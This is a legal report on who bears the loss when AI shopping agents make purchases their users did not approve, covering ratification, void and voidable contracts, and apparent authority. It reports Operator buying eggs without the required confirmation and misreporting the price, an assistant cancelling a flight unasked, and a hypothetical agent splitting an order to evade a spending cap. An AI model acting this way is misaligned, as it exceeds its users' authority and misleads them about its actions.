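# Void or voidable: the legal effect of AI agents' unauthorized transactions

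## How AI agents come to make transactions nobody approved

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. People use such agents to buy groceries, reserve tables and book flights, and firms use them to order supplies. Sometimes an agent buys something its user never asked for, or spends more than the user allowed. A court might then hold the user to the deal, let the user cancel it, or treat it as never having bound the user. Most of the rules that courts apply are older than AI agents and come from the law on human agents, mistakes in contracts and payments, though some newer statutes deal with automated contracting directly. The rules also affect who loses money, because undoing a deal usually costs something.

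### What an agent needs in order to buy

Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* uses the term "transactional agent" for a system that can spend money or enter contracts for someone. Such a system connects a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to tools that act on the outside world, such as a web browser or a link to a payment processor. To complete a purchase, it needs an instruction, a way to pay and a seller whose systems will take the order. Many products also let the user set a limit.

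Users give AI agents instructions in ordinary language, which leave out details. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a document to be sent by overnight mail without naming a courier. A human assistant uses common sense to choose one. An AI agent also has to choose, and some unwanted purchases result from such choices.

Users can limit an agent's spending through instructions or, more reliably, through the payment system. An instruction such as "spend no more than $100" works only if the model follows it. Visa says its network enforces the spending limits, merchant-type restrictions and approval requirements that the user has chosen, so a payment above the cap should fail whatever the agent attempts. A prepaid balance has a similar effect, because the agent cannot spend more than the user has loaded. PayBox, a wallet from the payments company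 MoonPay that Fortune (2026) covered in July, lets a user load money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency for a Claude or ChatGPT agent to spend.

Users give agents credentials in several ways and do not always notice which one they have used. A user who logs an agent into a shopping account also lets it use any card saved there. Instinct, a personal assistant that takes requests by text message, gets wider access. Users connect it to their credit card, Google workspace, Slack and password manager, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). Newer wallets give the seller a payment token, which is a substitute number, instead of the real card details.

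The last step is the seller's checkout. An agent can click through a website as a person would, or send the order directly to the seller's computers. VentureBeat described the second method in its account of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that OpenAI built with the payments company Stripe. ChatGPT sends the order details to the merchant's own system, and the merchant remains the seller on record, responsible for delivery and returns. Some agents, such as Instinct's, telephone businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, notes that since 2 August EU rules have required such systems to disclose that they are not human. In each case, the seller typically receives an order and a working means of payment. It does not usually receive the user's instructions, and much of the law of agency depends on that gap.

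### What agents could buy in late 2026

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, pay by card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but the wallet opened only to US subscribers on the Pro plan. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once. The agent helps assemble a purchase, and the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The wallet charges the card using a token and records what the user approved.

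An agent that works this way should make few purchases that nobody approved. But OpenAI intends to go further, and expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely by approving a spending limit, a category of goods or a period in advance. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks the change is inevitable and right, since a system that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent."

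Other products already cover a good deal of ordinary spending. In September, Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that Lola books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. In June, Visa and OpenAI announced a plan to let agents pay, in principle, at any of the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Fortune (2026) described Mastercard tools that let a business authorize an agent to buy services for it, and gave the example of a coffee shop whose agent buys web and advertising services for a launch.

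Growth has been uneven. Instant Checkout, OpenAI's earlier attempt at shopping inside ChatGPT, closed in March 2026 after few merchants joined, partly because of a 4% fee on each sale (Quartz, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that many platforms still do not let their agents operate wholly on their own, and lists confirmation prompts, alerts and caps on purchase size among the measures providers use.

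### The parties, and the word "agent"

This report refers to four parties. The user is the person or firm the AI agent acts for. The developer is the company that builds or supplies the agent. The counterparty is the other side of the transaction, usually a seller. The payment provider moves the money, and the term covers the bank that issued the card, the card network and any wallet in between. One company can hold two of these roles, and the user is not always the buyer. Riedl and Desai mention an airline whose chatbot offered a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In that case, the airline was the user and the customer was the counterparty.

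A contract is an agreement that the courts will enforce. A principal is a person who has someone else act for them, under their control. A legal agent is the person who agrees to act this way, and can often make contracts that bind the principal. For instance, a house buyer is a principal, and the estate agent who negotiates for the buyer is a legal agent. A bar manager who orders stock for the bar's owner is also a legal agent.

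An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Riedl and Desai point out that legal agency depends on the agent's consent, which software does not give. Stern and Greenwood add that software is not a legal entity, so nobody can sue it. They think the developer might in some cases be the user's legal agent, which would make the developer answerable for what its product does. Riedl and Desai illustrate the practical difference with an assistant who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150. A human assistant would owe the extra $50, but if the assistant is software, one of the four parties has to pay it.

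Wagman has a similar list of candidates: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the company whose model misunderstood it, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment provider. When an agent stays within its spending power but departs from what the user wanted, she writes, "No rule decides among them today." That seems too strong. Courts have long had rules for agents who depart from their instructions and for buyers who make mistakes. Those rules will produce an answer if somebody brings a case, though it is much less certain that the answer will suit software.

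### Three things called "authorization"

Writers on AI shopping use "authorized" in at least three senses, and a purchase can pass one test and fail another.

The first sense is the user's grant of power to the agent, which lawyers call actual authority. It includes what the user said and what those words reasonably imply, such as the choice of courier for the overnight letter. An unauthorized act, in the sense that matters most here, is a transaction outside that grant, though it may still bind the user on some other ground.

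The second is a platform's permission to enter its site. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse, Meta's AI agent, from shopping there, and that United Airlines announced a policy in November restricting agents' access to its digital platforms, including through travel agencies. Amazon has also sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. These disputes are about who may use a website. A site's ban on agents does not by itself put a purchase outside the authority the user granted, because the agent can still buy exactly what the user asked for.

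The third is consent to a payment, which concerns the user and the bank. A bank may count a purchase as authorized just because the user gave the agent a card. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, described the position in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." Painter is not a banker, and his remark simplifies the payment statutes, but it explains why some banks would rather keep agents away from their cards. JPMorgan Chase has begun to block agents from shopping with credit cards that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

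Wagman's example of a family holiday shows that a transaction can be authorized in one sense but not another. A user gives an agent a $5,000 budget, and the agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user consented to the payments and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is not the one the user asked for. The user's complaint is about the first sense of authorization. The other two matter where they change who pays. For example, a cardholder who can get the charge reversed may never need to argue about the contract.

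### Purchases that users say they did not approve

The best-documented case is an early one, from February 2025. *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), in The Washington Post, describes technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler's test of Operator, an agent that OpenAI had just released as a preview and that worked by moving a cursor around its own web browser. Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered and logged it into his grocery accounts, which had saved cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to the basket to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart and bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 while he was away from his computer. Fees and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from his card company's alert.

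Operator then misreported the price as $19.68. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase, and the company told Fowler that it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The eggs arrived, and his article mentions no refund. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements, and AARP notes that OpenAI's later agent mode asks permission before a purchase. Although this is a single incident, it is well documented, with a first-hand account, an itemized bill and an admission from the developer.

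There is less evidence for more recent reports. In September 2026, Direct Message News collected complaints about Instinct that users had posted on X. A man in Los Angeles reported a $200 cancellation fee after the assistant booked a restaurant table without his authorization. Another user said it cancelled a flight after being asked to look up the cancellation terms. Without the messages these users sent to the assistant, it is hard to judge what they had allowed. If the second account is accurate, it shows that an agent can do harm by ending a contract as well as by making one.

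Users can overlook unwanted items even when they confirm a purchase themselves. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs in November after his agent added four cartons of 18 to a grocery cart, though eggs were not on his shopping list. According to the agent's message, Smith checked out the cart himself, which probably makes his case legally different from Fowler's. Fowler never agreed to buy anything, whereas Smith approved an order without noticing what was in it, which looks more like a mistake than a lack of authority.

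### An invented example: the office chairs

These sums are all small, and nobody is likely to go to court over them. In a larger, invented example, a small firm lets its AI agent order office chairs, up to $10,000 an order. The agent orders $40,000 worth from a single seller, and the seller delivers them.

If the seller takes the chairs back, they are worth $34,000 to it after shipping, so unwinding the deal loses $6,000. If the firm has to keep them, it has no use for them and can resell them for $28,000, so enforcing the deal loses $12,000. The law determines which of these happens and who bears the loss.

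| What happens | Firm loses | Seller loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps the chairs and pays $40,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| The seller takes the chairs back and refunds $40,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| The seller takes the chairs back and refunds $34,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |

The last two rows differ only in who pays for the return, so a rule that lets the firm cancel must also assign the $6,000 cost. A claim against the developer could shift the loss again in any of the three rows.

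If the law holds the firm to the order, the firm could also offer the seller money to take the chairs back. Any payment between $6,000 and $12,000 would leave both of them better off than a resale would, provided they can reach terms cheaply, because the figures leave out lawyers' fees and delay. The figures also treat the delivery as one lot, although a real firm might want to keep the first $10,000 worth.

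## Void, voidable, and not binding until ratified

Whether the firm in the office-chair example can keep all, some or none of the chairs depends first on what is wrong with the order. A contract can fail in several ways, and the differences matter most when one side is slow to object or somebody has already resold the goods.

### Kinds of invalidity

A void contract has no legal effect from the start, whatever anyone does later. The usual English example is Cundy v Lindsay, an 1878 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which Oxford University Press' *Contract Law* reprints in part. Alfred Blenkarn rented a room on Wood Street in London and ordered handkerchiefs by letter from Lindsay, a linen manufacturer. He signed the letters so that they seemed to come from Blenkiron & Co., a respectable firm on the same street. Lindsay sent the goods on credit and Blenkarn never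 paid. The judges held that Lindsay had no contract with Blenkarn, because it did not know of him and had meant to deal only with Blenkiron.

A voidable contract is valid until the party entitled to cancel it does so. Contracts obtained by fraud are usually voidable. Lord Nicholls explained why in the House of Lords case *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003). A seller who believes a lie still intends to sell, so there is an agreement. The lie entitles the seller to cancel it, but the buyer owns the goods until the seller does so. Lord Nicholls dissented from the result, but this part of his reasoning is orthodox.

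An unenforceable contract is a genuine agreement that a court will not enforce against one of the parties, usually because the law requires a signed document and there is none. Sales of land are a common example. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains a similar rule for agents. The Restatement, a summary of US agency law by a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, is not a statute, but American courts often follow it. Under section 3.02, if the law requires a signed document to prove an agent's authority, the contract does not bind the principal without one, unless the principal led somebody to rely on that authority.

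The last column of the table below covers a contract that an agent made without authority and the user has not approved. It applies only if nothing else binds the user, in particular apparent authority, which arises when a seller reasonably infers from the user's own words or conduct that the agent has authority.

| | Void | Voidable | Unenforceable | Unauthorized, not yet ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
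| Effect before anyone acts | None | Binds both sides | Valid, but a court will not enforce it against one side | Does not bind the user |
| Who may invoke the defect | Anyone whose rights depend on it | Only the party with the right to cancel, such as the victim of a fraud | The party who did not sign | The user; in some countries the counterparty may also withdraw |
| Time limit | None for the defect itself, though a claim for the goods can expire | A reasonable time, usually from discovering the problem | None; it is a defense to a lawsuit | None for refusing, but often one for approving |
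| Does later approval cure it? | No; the parties need a new contract | Yes; it ends the right to cancel | Yes, if the missing signature is supplied | Yes, with effect from the date of the act |
| Someone who has since bought the goods in good faith | Must return them or pay their value | Keeps them, if the purchase came before the cancellation | Keeps them | Usually must return them, unless the user ratifies |

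### Why an unauthorized contract fits neither classic label

Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, describes a bike-shop owner who gives an assistant $5 to fetch a coffee. The assistant instead buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the shop's account. The assistant probably had no actual authority to buy it, and if nothing else binds the owner, the shop owes the seller nothing. But if the owner decides to keep the machine, the contract binds the shop and the seller as if the owner had approved it in advance.

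If the contract were void, the owner could not ratify it. It is not voidable either, because a voidable contract binds until somebody cancels it. An owner who did nothing would then owe $12,000, whereas an owner who does nothing about an unauthorized contract generally owes nothing. This difference can decide the case when a user has not noticed what an AI agent bought.

Older writers blurred the distinction between these terms. *Defences Of Agents Against Their Principals*, a reprint from a nineteenth-century treatise on Chest of Books, states that ratification cannot validate a void act but gives a "merely voidable" one full authority from the beginning. The writer seems to have used "voidable" to mean "open to approval", which is not its current legal definition. The modern formula in Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, uses neither word. It provides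 that an act without authority does not bind the principal and the third party to each other, except in a case of apparent authority.

Courts can still classify unauthorized transactions as void or voidable. Maitland Chambers' *Barclays Bank PLC v Trevor Guy* (2008) summarizes an English case in which a landowner signed a transfer of his property and left it with his solicitor, who may have released it without authority after a fraudster deceived him. The court held the transfer voidable, not void, and the bank kept its security because nobody had cancelled the transfer when the bank registered its mortgage. However, the landowner had signed the document himself, unlike a user whose AI agent composes and sends the whole order.

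German law puts unauthorized contracts in their own category. Under section 177 of the civil code, as translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), such a contract takes effect only if the principal ratifies it. German lawyers call it *schwebend unwirksam*, roughly "ineffective for the time being". If the other party demands an answer, the principal has two weeks to ratify, and silence counts as refusal. Section 178 also lets the other party withdraw before ratification, unless it knew when the contract was made that the agent lacked authority.

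If the principal refuses to ratify, section 179 makes the agent liable. The other party can demand either performance or damages, but an agent who did not know they lacked authority owes only what the other party lost by relying on that authority. The rule presupposes an agent who can pay, which software cannot do.

### How ratification works

Chapter 4 of the Restatement sets out the conditions for ratification. The $40,000 order for office chairs, which exceeded a $10,000 limit, illustrates how they work together.

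A firm can ratify a transaction only if someone acted, or claimed to act, as its agent (section 4.03). The firm must also have existed at the time of the transaction and have legal capacity when it ratifies (section 4.04). *Ratification*, by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's reporter (lead drafter), compares these rules with those of other countries. English law requires the principal to have capacity both when the agent acts and when the principal ratifies. Unlike the Restatement, it also bars ratification if the seller had no notice that the buyer was acting for someone else. That difference could matter when an AI agent orders through an account in the developer's name without mentioning its user.

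To ratify the purchase, the firm must know the material facts (section 4.06). For the chairs, these would include the quantity, the price and probably the return terms. A firm can also choose to approve without knowing everything, but it then takes the risk. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated an example from the Restatement. A principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves the agent's purchase without inspecting it. The principal is still bound if the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring.

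In Kristensen, a marketing company, Click Media, paid a contractor to find customers for payday lenders, and the contractor sent text messages that broke a federal telemarketing law. The judges held that Click Media had not ratified the messages by accepting the leads they were meant to produce. Click Media did not know the messages were unlawful, and text advertising was too ordinary to give a reasonable person cause to investigate.

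Approval can be given by words or conduct (section 4.01). The most common conduct is keeping the benefit of the deal. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation that someone else took on for them if they know of it and accept its benefit. A firm has probably ratified the order if its staff use the chairs, but probably not if it keeps them boxed and asks the seller to collect them.

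The approval must also relate to the particular act. DeMott describes a Colorado case, Siener v. Zeff, in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund. The other driver's insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement, but the court held that it did not clearly do so, because nothing the client signed had indicated that it would.

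The firm must ratify the whole transaction or none of it (section 4.07). It cannot ratify the first $10,000 worth of chairs and send back the rest, unless the seller agrees to what would be a new contract. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, which sets out California's jury instruction with notes, cites the same rule that a principal cannot split a transaction and accept only the benefits. A firm that ratifies also answers for how the agent got the deal, including any misrepresentation to the seller. In an example from Chest of Books' *Authorization By Ratification*, an agent delivers coal that he had no authority to sell and breaks a window while unloading it. By accepting the price, the principal becomes liable for the window. According to DeMott, Dutch law is a partial exception, because a third party may have to accept a partial ratification where that is consistent with its duty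 to limit its own losses.

Under section 4.05, ratification has no effect once the seller has withdrawn or circumstances have changed so much that holding the seller to the deal would be unfair. English law requires ratification within a reasonable time. Belgian law sets no time limit, although a long silence can itself count as ratification. If the firm tells the seller that it approves the deal and the seller relies on this to its detriment, section 4.08 may stop the firm from later denying that it ratified the deal.

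Once effective, ratification applies from the date of the act (section 4.02), but it does not override rights that other people acquired in the meantime. Suppose an AI agent sells a machine without authority on Monday, a manager sells the same machine to somebody else on Tuesday, and the firm ratifies Monday's sale on Wednesday. The Tuesday buyer keeps the machine. PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20210*, a Guam statute taken from California's civil code, provides a version of this limit under which no unauthorized act can become valid retroactively to the prejudice of third persons without their consent.

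Ratification can also cost the user a claim against the agent. In Rakestraw v. Rodrigues (1972), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had ratified forgeries of her signature could no longer sue the man responsible. A principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss, however, keeps the claim. In DeMott's example, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority, the borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what it can. Filing that claim does not release the agent. If a court treated the developer of an AI agent as the user's legal agent, as Stern and Greenwood think possible, a user who kept the goods might weaken a claim against the developer. French and Belgian law let a principal preserve such a claim by expressly reserving rights against the agent when ratifying.

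### Silence after an automated receipt

Most online purchases produce a confirmation email within seconds. Suppose the chair seller's system sends one to the firm and nobody replies.

If nobody read the receipt, there should be no ratification. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. An unread receipt would not support a seller's argument that the firm knew enough to investigate, because nobody learned anything from it. Even a receipt that someone glanced at may look routine if the firm gets hundreds of them. A notice that an order was four times the firm's limit would be different if a person saw it. Many users let the AI agent that places their orders also sort their email. It would be odd to treat the agent's handling of a receipt as the user's informed approval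 of what the agent had done, although a seller might well argue this.

If someone at the firm read the receipt and said nothing, the seller's case is stronger but still weak. DeMott writes that silence alone does not show consent, even when the principal knows all the material facts. Silence can show consent in light of the parties' earlier dealings. If a firm has paid for ten oversized orders from the same seller without complaint, the seller has reason to read its silence about the eleventh as approval.

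Those earlier payments may also have given the agent implied authority. *Agentic AI Part II*, a note by the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that such authority may arise where a user has repeatedly let an AI agent perform a category of tasks without intervening. The eleventh order might then need no ratification, because the agent had authority to place it.

Delivery changes the firm's position further because it can now use the goods or return them. American cases differ on how much the firm must know before using the goods amounts to ratification. In the Arkansas case *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), a company knew that its agent had signed a contract but did not know all the terms. It accepted some of the benefits, and the court held it to the whole contract. That is hard to reconcile with an instruction that requires full knowledge, unless the company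 had chosen to proceed without asking. A user who knows that an AI agent has bought something and starts using the purchase would be unwise to rely on not knowing the terms.

Geoffrey Fowler, for example, could still ratify the purchase of eggs from the shop after raising the matter with OpenAI. If he then ate the eggs, the seller could reasonably say that he had accepted the deal.

### Does ratification give the user a free option?

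The main complaint about ratification is that it lets the user wait to see how a deal turns out before accepting it. DeMott compares it to an option, a right to take up a deal later at a price fixed now. To see what the option could be worth, suppose a firm's AI agent orders copper for $100,000 without authority, and by the time the firm decides whether to ratify, the same copper is equally likely to cost $108,000 or $92,000.

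| Market price when the firm decides | What the firm does | Firm's gain | Seller's position compared with having no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $108,000 | Ratifies and pays $100,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 worse |
| $92,000 | Disowns the order | $0 | No change |
| Average | | $4,000 | $4,000 worse |

Under an ordinary binding contract, the firm would gain $8,000 in the first case and lose $8,000 in the second, for an average of zero. The power to ratify is therefore worth $4,000 to the firm, at the seller's expense. The table also leaves out what the seller does while the firm decides whether to ratify. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the other organization acts on such an order by shipping goods, allocating stock or committing its own subcontractors, and that at machine speed this may happen before anyone can intervene.

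Several of the rules already described reduce the value of the option. If the firm ratifies, it must take the whole deal, not only the profitable parts. It cannot wait until ratifying would be unfair to the seller, and it cannot use the copper while it decides.

The seller also has ways to end the uncertainty, though these vary by country. In the United States it can withdraw at any time before ratification, apparently even if it knew that the agent lacked authority. In England it cannot, because a later ratification takes effect retroactively, from before the attempt to withdraw. According to Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, let a third party refuse to be bound if it neither knew nor ought to have known that the agent lacked authority. They also let any third party give the principal a reasonable deadline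 to ratify. DeMott notes that an early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, another model code, treated a principal's silence after such a deadline as ratification, and that a later version reversed this.

A seller can use these protections to withdraw or demand an answer only if it suspects that something is wrong, and an ordinary-looking order with a working card gives it no reason to. The rules therefore work poorly against a user who notices the mistake early and keeps quiet, though they work well against one who hesitates openly. Against the quiet user, the seller's best protection is probably apparent authority, which can hold the user to the order whether the price has risen or fallen.

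How often users exploit the option is uncertain. DeMott observes that in the United States, principals rarely rely on ratification to hold a third party to a bargain. Third parties almost always are the ones who rely on it, usually to make a principal liable. That suggests the problem has been small, but she has in mind cases involving human agents, who make far fewer deals than software can. A firm could set its AI agent's limits low, let the agent exceed them, and approve only the orders that turned out well. Doing this for long would be risky, because a pattern of approvals is evidence that the agent had authority for all the orders, including the bad ones.

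### Who owns the van?

The choice of category matters most when the goods have passed to a third party. Suppose a firm tells its AI agent to sell a used van for no less than $20,000, which is what it is worth. The agent agrees to sell it to a trader for $14,000. An employee who does not know the price hands over the keys, and the trader resells the van for $19,000 to a florist, who acts in good faith and does not know about the price floor.

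If the first sale was binding, the trader became the owner of the van and then passed ownership to the florist. The firm has lost $6,000, the trader has made $5,000, and the florist has a van worth $1,000 more than it cost.

If the first sale was voidable, the florist is still safe as long as the resale came before the firm cancelled. The standard authority is Phillips v Brooks (1919), reprinted by Oxford University Press. A man named North told a jeweler he was Sir George Bullough and left with a £450 ring after writing a check that later bounced. He pledged the ring to lenders who advanced him £350 in good faith. The judge held that the jeweler had meant to contract with the man in front of him, whoever he was. The sale was voidable for fraud, but North owned the ring when he pledged it, so the lenders won.

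If the first sale was void, the trader never owned the van and could not pass ownership to the florist. In Cundy v Lindsay, Blenkarn had sold 250 dozen of the handkerchiefs to Cundy, an innocent buyer, before anyone discovered the fraud. Cundy had to pay Lindsay for them. The florist would likewise have to return the van or pay its value, and then try to recover $19,000 from the trader.

Lord Nicholls called the distinction between these two kinds of fraud unconvincing, and it is hard to disagree. Both sellers believed a lie about who would pay them, but only one of the two innocent buyers kept the goods. The majority in Shogun nevertheless kept the distinction for written contracts. A fraudster had used a stolen driving license to get a car on credit, and according to the Law Gazette's *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson*, he could not pass ownership to the innocent man who bought it from him.

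American law protects later buyers more. Under section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the sales statute in force in nearly every state, a person with voidable title can pass good title to someone who pays value in good faith. The New York text appears in the New York State Senate's *Power to Transfer; Good Faith Purchase of Goods; "Entrusting"* (2014). When the owner has delivered the goods under a purchase, the rule applies even if the buyer lied about his identity or paid with a bad check, so Cundy would probably have kept his handkerchiefs in New York. A thief cannot pass good title because he has none. LexPlug's *Midway Auto Sales, Inc. v. Clarkson* summarizes an Arkansas case about a man who bought a vehicle with a bad check. The court held that he could pass good title because the seller had parted with the vehicle voluntarily, and the later buyers kept it.

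None of these cases quite matches the sale of the van, because nobody lied to the firm and its agent had no power to sell at that price. In Phillips, the judge distinguished the case of a person who pretends to buy for someone he has no authority to bind, and accepted that ownership of the goods does not pass to that person. The same logic on the seller's side suggests that an unauthorized sale gives the trader no title until the firm ratifies it, so for the florist it works like a void sale until then.

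Under one exception, in the UCC, an owner who entrusts goods to a merchant who deals in goods of that kind gives the merchant power to pass the owner's rights to an ordinary customer, whatever conditions the owner and merchant agreed. If the firm had left the van with a used-car dealer, and the dealer's AI agent had sold it below the floor, the customer would own it. But the van in the example stood in the firm's own yard, so this rule does not help the trader. The trader might argue instead that the employee delivered the van under a purchase by handing over the keys, which would give the trader at least a voidable title. The situations that section 2-403 lists involve deceit, bad checks and cash sales, not a lack of authority, so it is unclear whether this argument would succeed.

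| The sale to the trader was | Who owns the van | Who bears the loss if the trader disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, or unauthorized and later ratified | Florist | Firm, $6,000 |
| Voidable, and the resale came first | Florist | Firm, $6,000 |
| Voidable, and the firm cancelled first | Usually the firm | Florist, $19,000 |
| Void | Firm | Florist, $19,000 |
| Unauthorized and never ratified | Usually the firm | Florist, $19,000 |

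If the trader is solvent and honest, the outcomes in the last three rows are less harsh. The firm refunds $14,000 and the trader repays the florist $19,000, which puts everyone back where they started except for the inconvenience.

The firm can lose the van by its own conduct after the sale. Page explains in *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, that a principal ratifies a contract by delivering goods under it only if the principal knew of the contract. The employee's handing over the keys therefore should not count as ratification. But Page also says that a principal who receives money that could only have come from an unauthorized sale ratifies it. If the firm finds $14,000 in its account, works out where it came from and keeps it, the florist can argue that the firm has ratified the sale. A firm that wants the van back should quickly offer to return the money.

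### If the software is only a tool

All of this assumes that an AI agent's acts can be ratified, which is open to doubt. The Restatement defines ratification as approval of an act "done by another", and under section 4.03 the actor must have been an agent or purported to be one. An agent must be a person, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts can apply the agency requirement strictly, as in Kristensen. The company that sent the text messages had no contract or contact with the lenders and had not acted or claimed to act as their agent. The lenders therefore had nothing to ratify, even though the messages advertised loans like theirs.

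*Artificial acceptance*, by the English law firm Cripps, describes an AI system as an instrument through which the user acts. On this view, the user is a party to the contract from the start, has no need to ratify it, and takes the risk of using a tool with some autonomy. In the van example, the firm selling the van made the $14,000 sale itself. The sale is binding unless the firm can show a mistake or some other ground for escaping the contract, and the florist is safe.

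*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to avoid liability typically argue either that no agency ever existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. When the intermediary is human, the first argument often succeeds if the facts support it. But a user who persuades a court that an AI agent is only a tool may lose the right to argue that it exceeded its authority.

A court that wanted to keep ratification could look for a person behind the software. If the developer were the user's legal agent, the user could ratify what the developer had done through its product. American courts have also accepted that ratification can itself create an agency. In Justia's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find that a student-loan company had become the principal of debt collectors by ratifying their calling practices. Proskauer's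 *A Radical Change to Ratification* (2019), a law firm's commentary, points out that the company had no direct contract with the collectors and that the judges were split. The decision helps where two companies have no existing agency relationship, but it does not make a program a person.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to software and would instead use it as a list of harms that engineers should design against. They also mention a business owner who honored the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. An agency lawyer would say that he ratified the sales. If the software is only a tool, he was performing contracts that already bound him. Nobody had to decide which view was right because he was willing to honor the prices.

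If a court finds neither an agent nor a binding contract, the parties can still make a new contract. If the seller delivers $40,000 worth of chairs as an offer and the firm knowingly keeps them, an ordinary contract by conduct may arise without relying on agency law. The main difference from ratification is that a new contract does not apply retroactively. If the firm agreed a week after the resale to sell the trader the van for $14,000, the van would still have belonged to the firm during the week the florist had it.

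## When an AI agent's act binds its user

Under agency law, the firm with $40,000 worth of unwanted chairs is bound by the order if it actually authorized the purchase, or if the seller reasonably concluded from the firm's own conduct that it had. In either case, the firm cannot refuse the chairs, owes the full price, and has nothing left to ratify. Lawyers disagree about whether these tests apply to software. If they do not, the usual alternative is worse for the user.

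### What the user allowed

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants it done. That belief must rest on what the principal has said or done towards the agent. Express authority is what the principal puts into words. Implied authority covers whatever else a sensible agent would understand from the instructions, including the ordinary steps needed to carry them out.

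Riedl and Desai extend their courier example to show how much discretion this leaves the agent. The user allows up to $100 and wants the document to arrive by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. They think an agent that chose UPS would probably have authority, because the price was under the limit and the mail had recently been unreliable. The user would then have to pay UPS, even if they would rather have saved the $20.

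It is doubtful whether a program believes anything, but a court could avoid that question by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions. On that test, the $40,000 order is plainly outside a $10,000 limit. The answer is less obvious if the chairs cost $9,900 and shipping brings the bill to $10,300. The firm's past invoices might show whether it normally counted shipping towards the limit. The answer is also less obvious if the agent places four orders of $10,000 in one afternoon, each within the limit as worded. A human buyer who did this would know that they were evading the limit, and would probably have no authority for at least the last three orders. The agent's log could matter, for example if it showed that the agent split the purchase only after the payment system had refused a single charge of $40,000.

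An agent can also have authority and use it badly. If the firm asks for comfortable chairs and the agent picks uncomfortable ones for $9,000, the order binds the firm. In Wagman's example of the family holiday, the flights for the wrong weekend fall outside the agent's authority if the user gave the dates. The hotel 40 minutes from the beach is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the user required a short walk to the beach or only mentioned that the family likes swimming.

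A purchase can fall outside the agent's authority even when the price is within the user's limit. Legal agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the principal's benefit and not for anyone else's. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's developer has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty, and English courts generally hold that an agent has no actual authority to act against the principal's interests. The user might never learn about the $425 offer, so this argument may be hard to use in practice. If the user does learn of it, the seller is in a weak position, because a seller that paid for the preference can hardly say it thought the agent was acting loyally.

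### What the seller could reasonably believe

Apparent authority protects a seller who had no way of knowing the agent's real instructions. Under the Restatement, the seller must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. English judges usually describe this as the other party relying on a representation by the principal, which can be made by conduct. In Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties (1964), a company's directors let a fellow director, Kapoor, run its business, although they had never appointed him managing director. He hired architects, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay their fees because the board had represented him as its managing director by letting him act as one.

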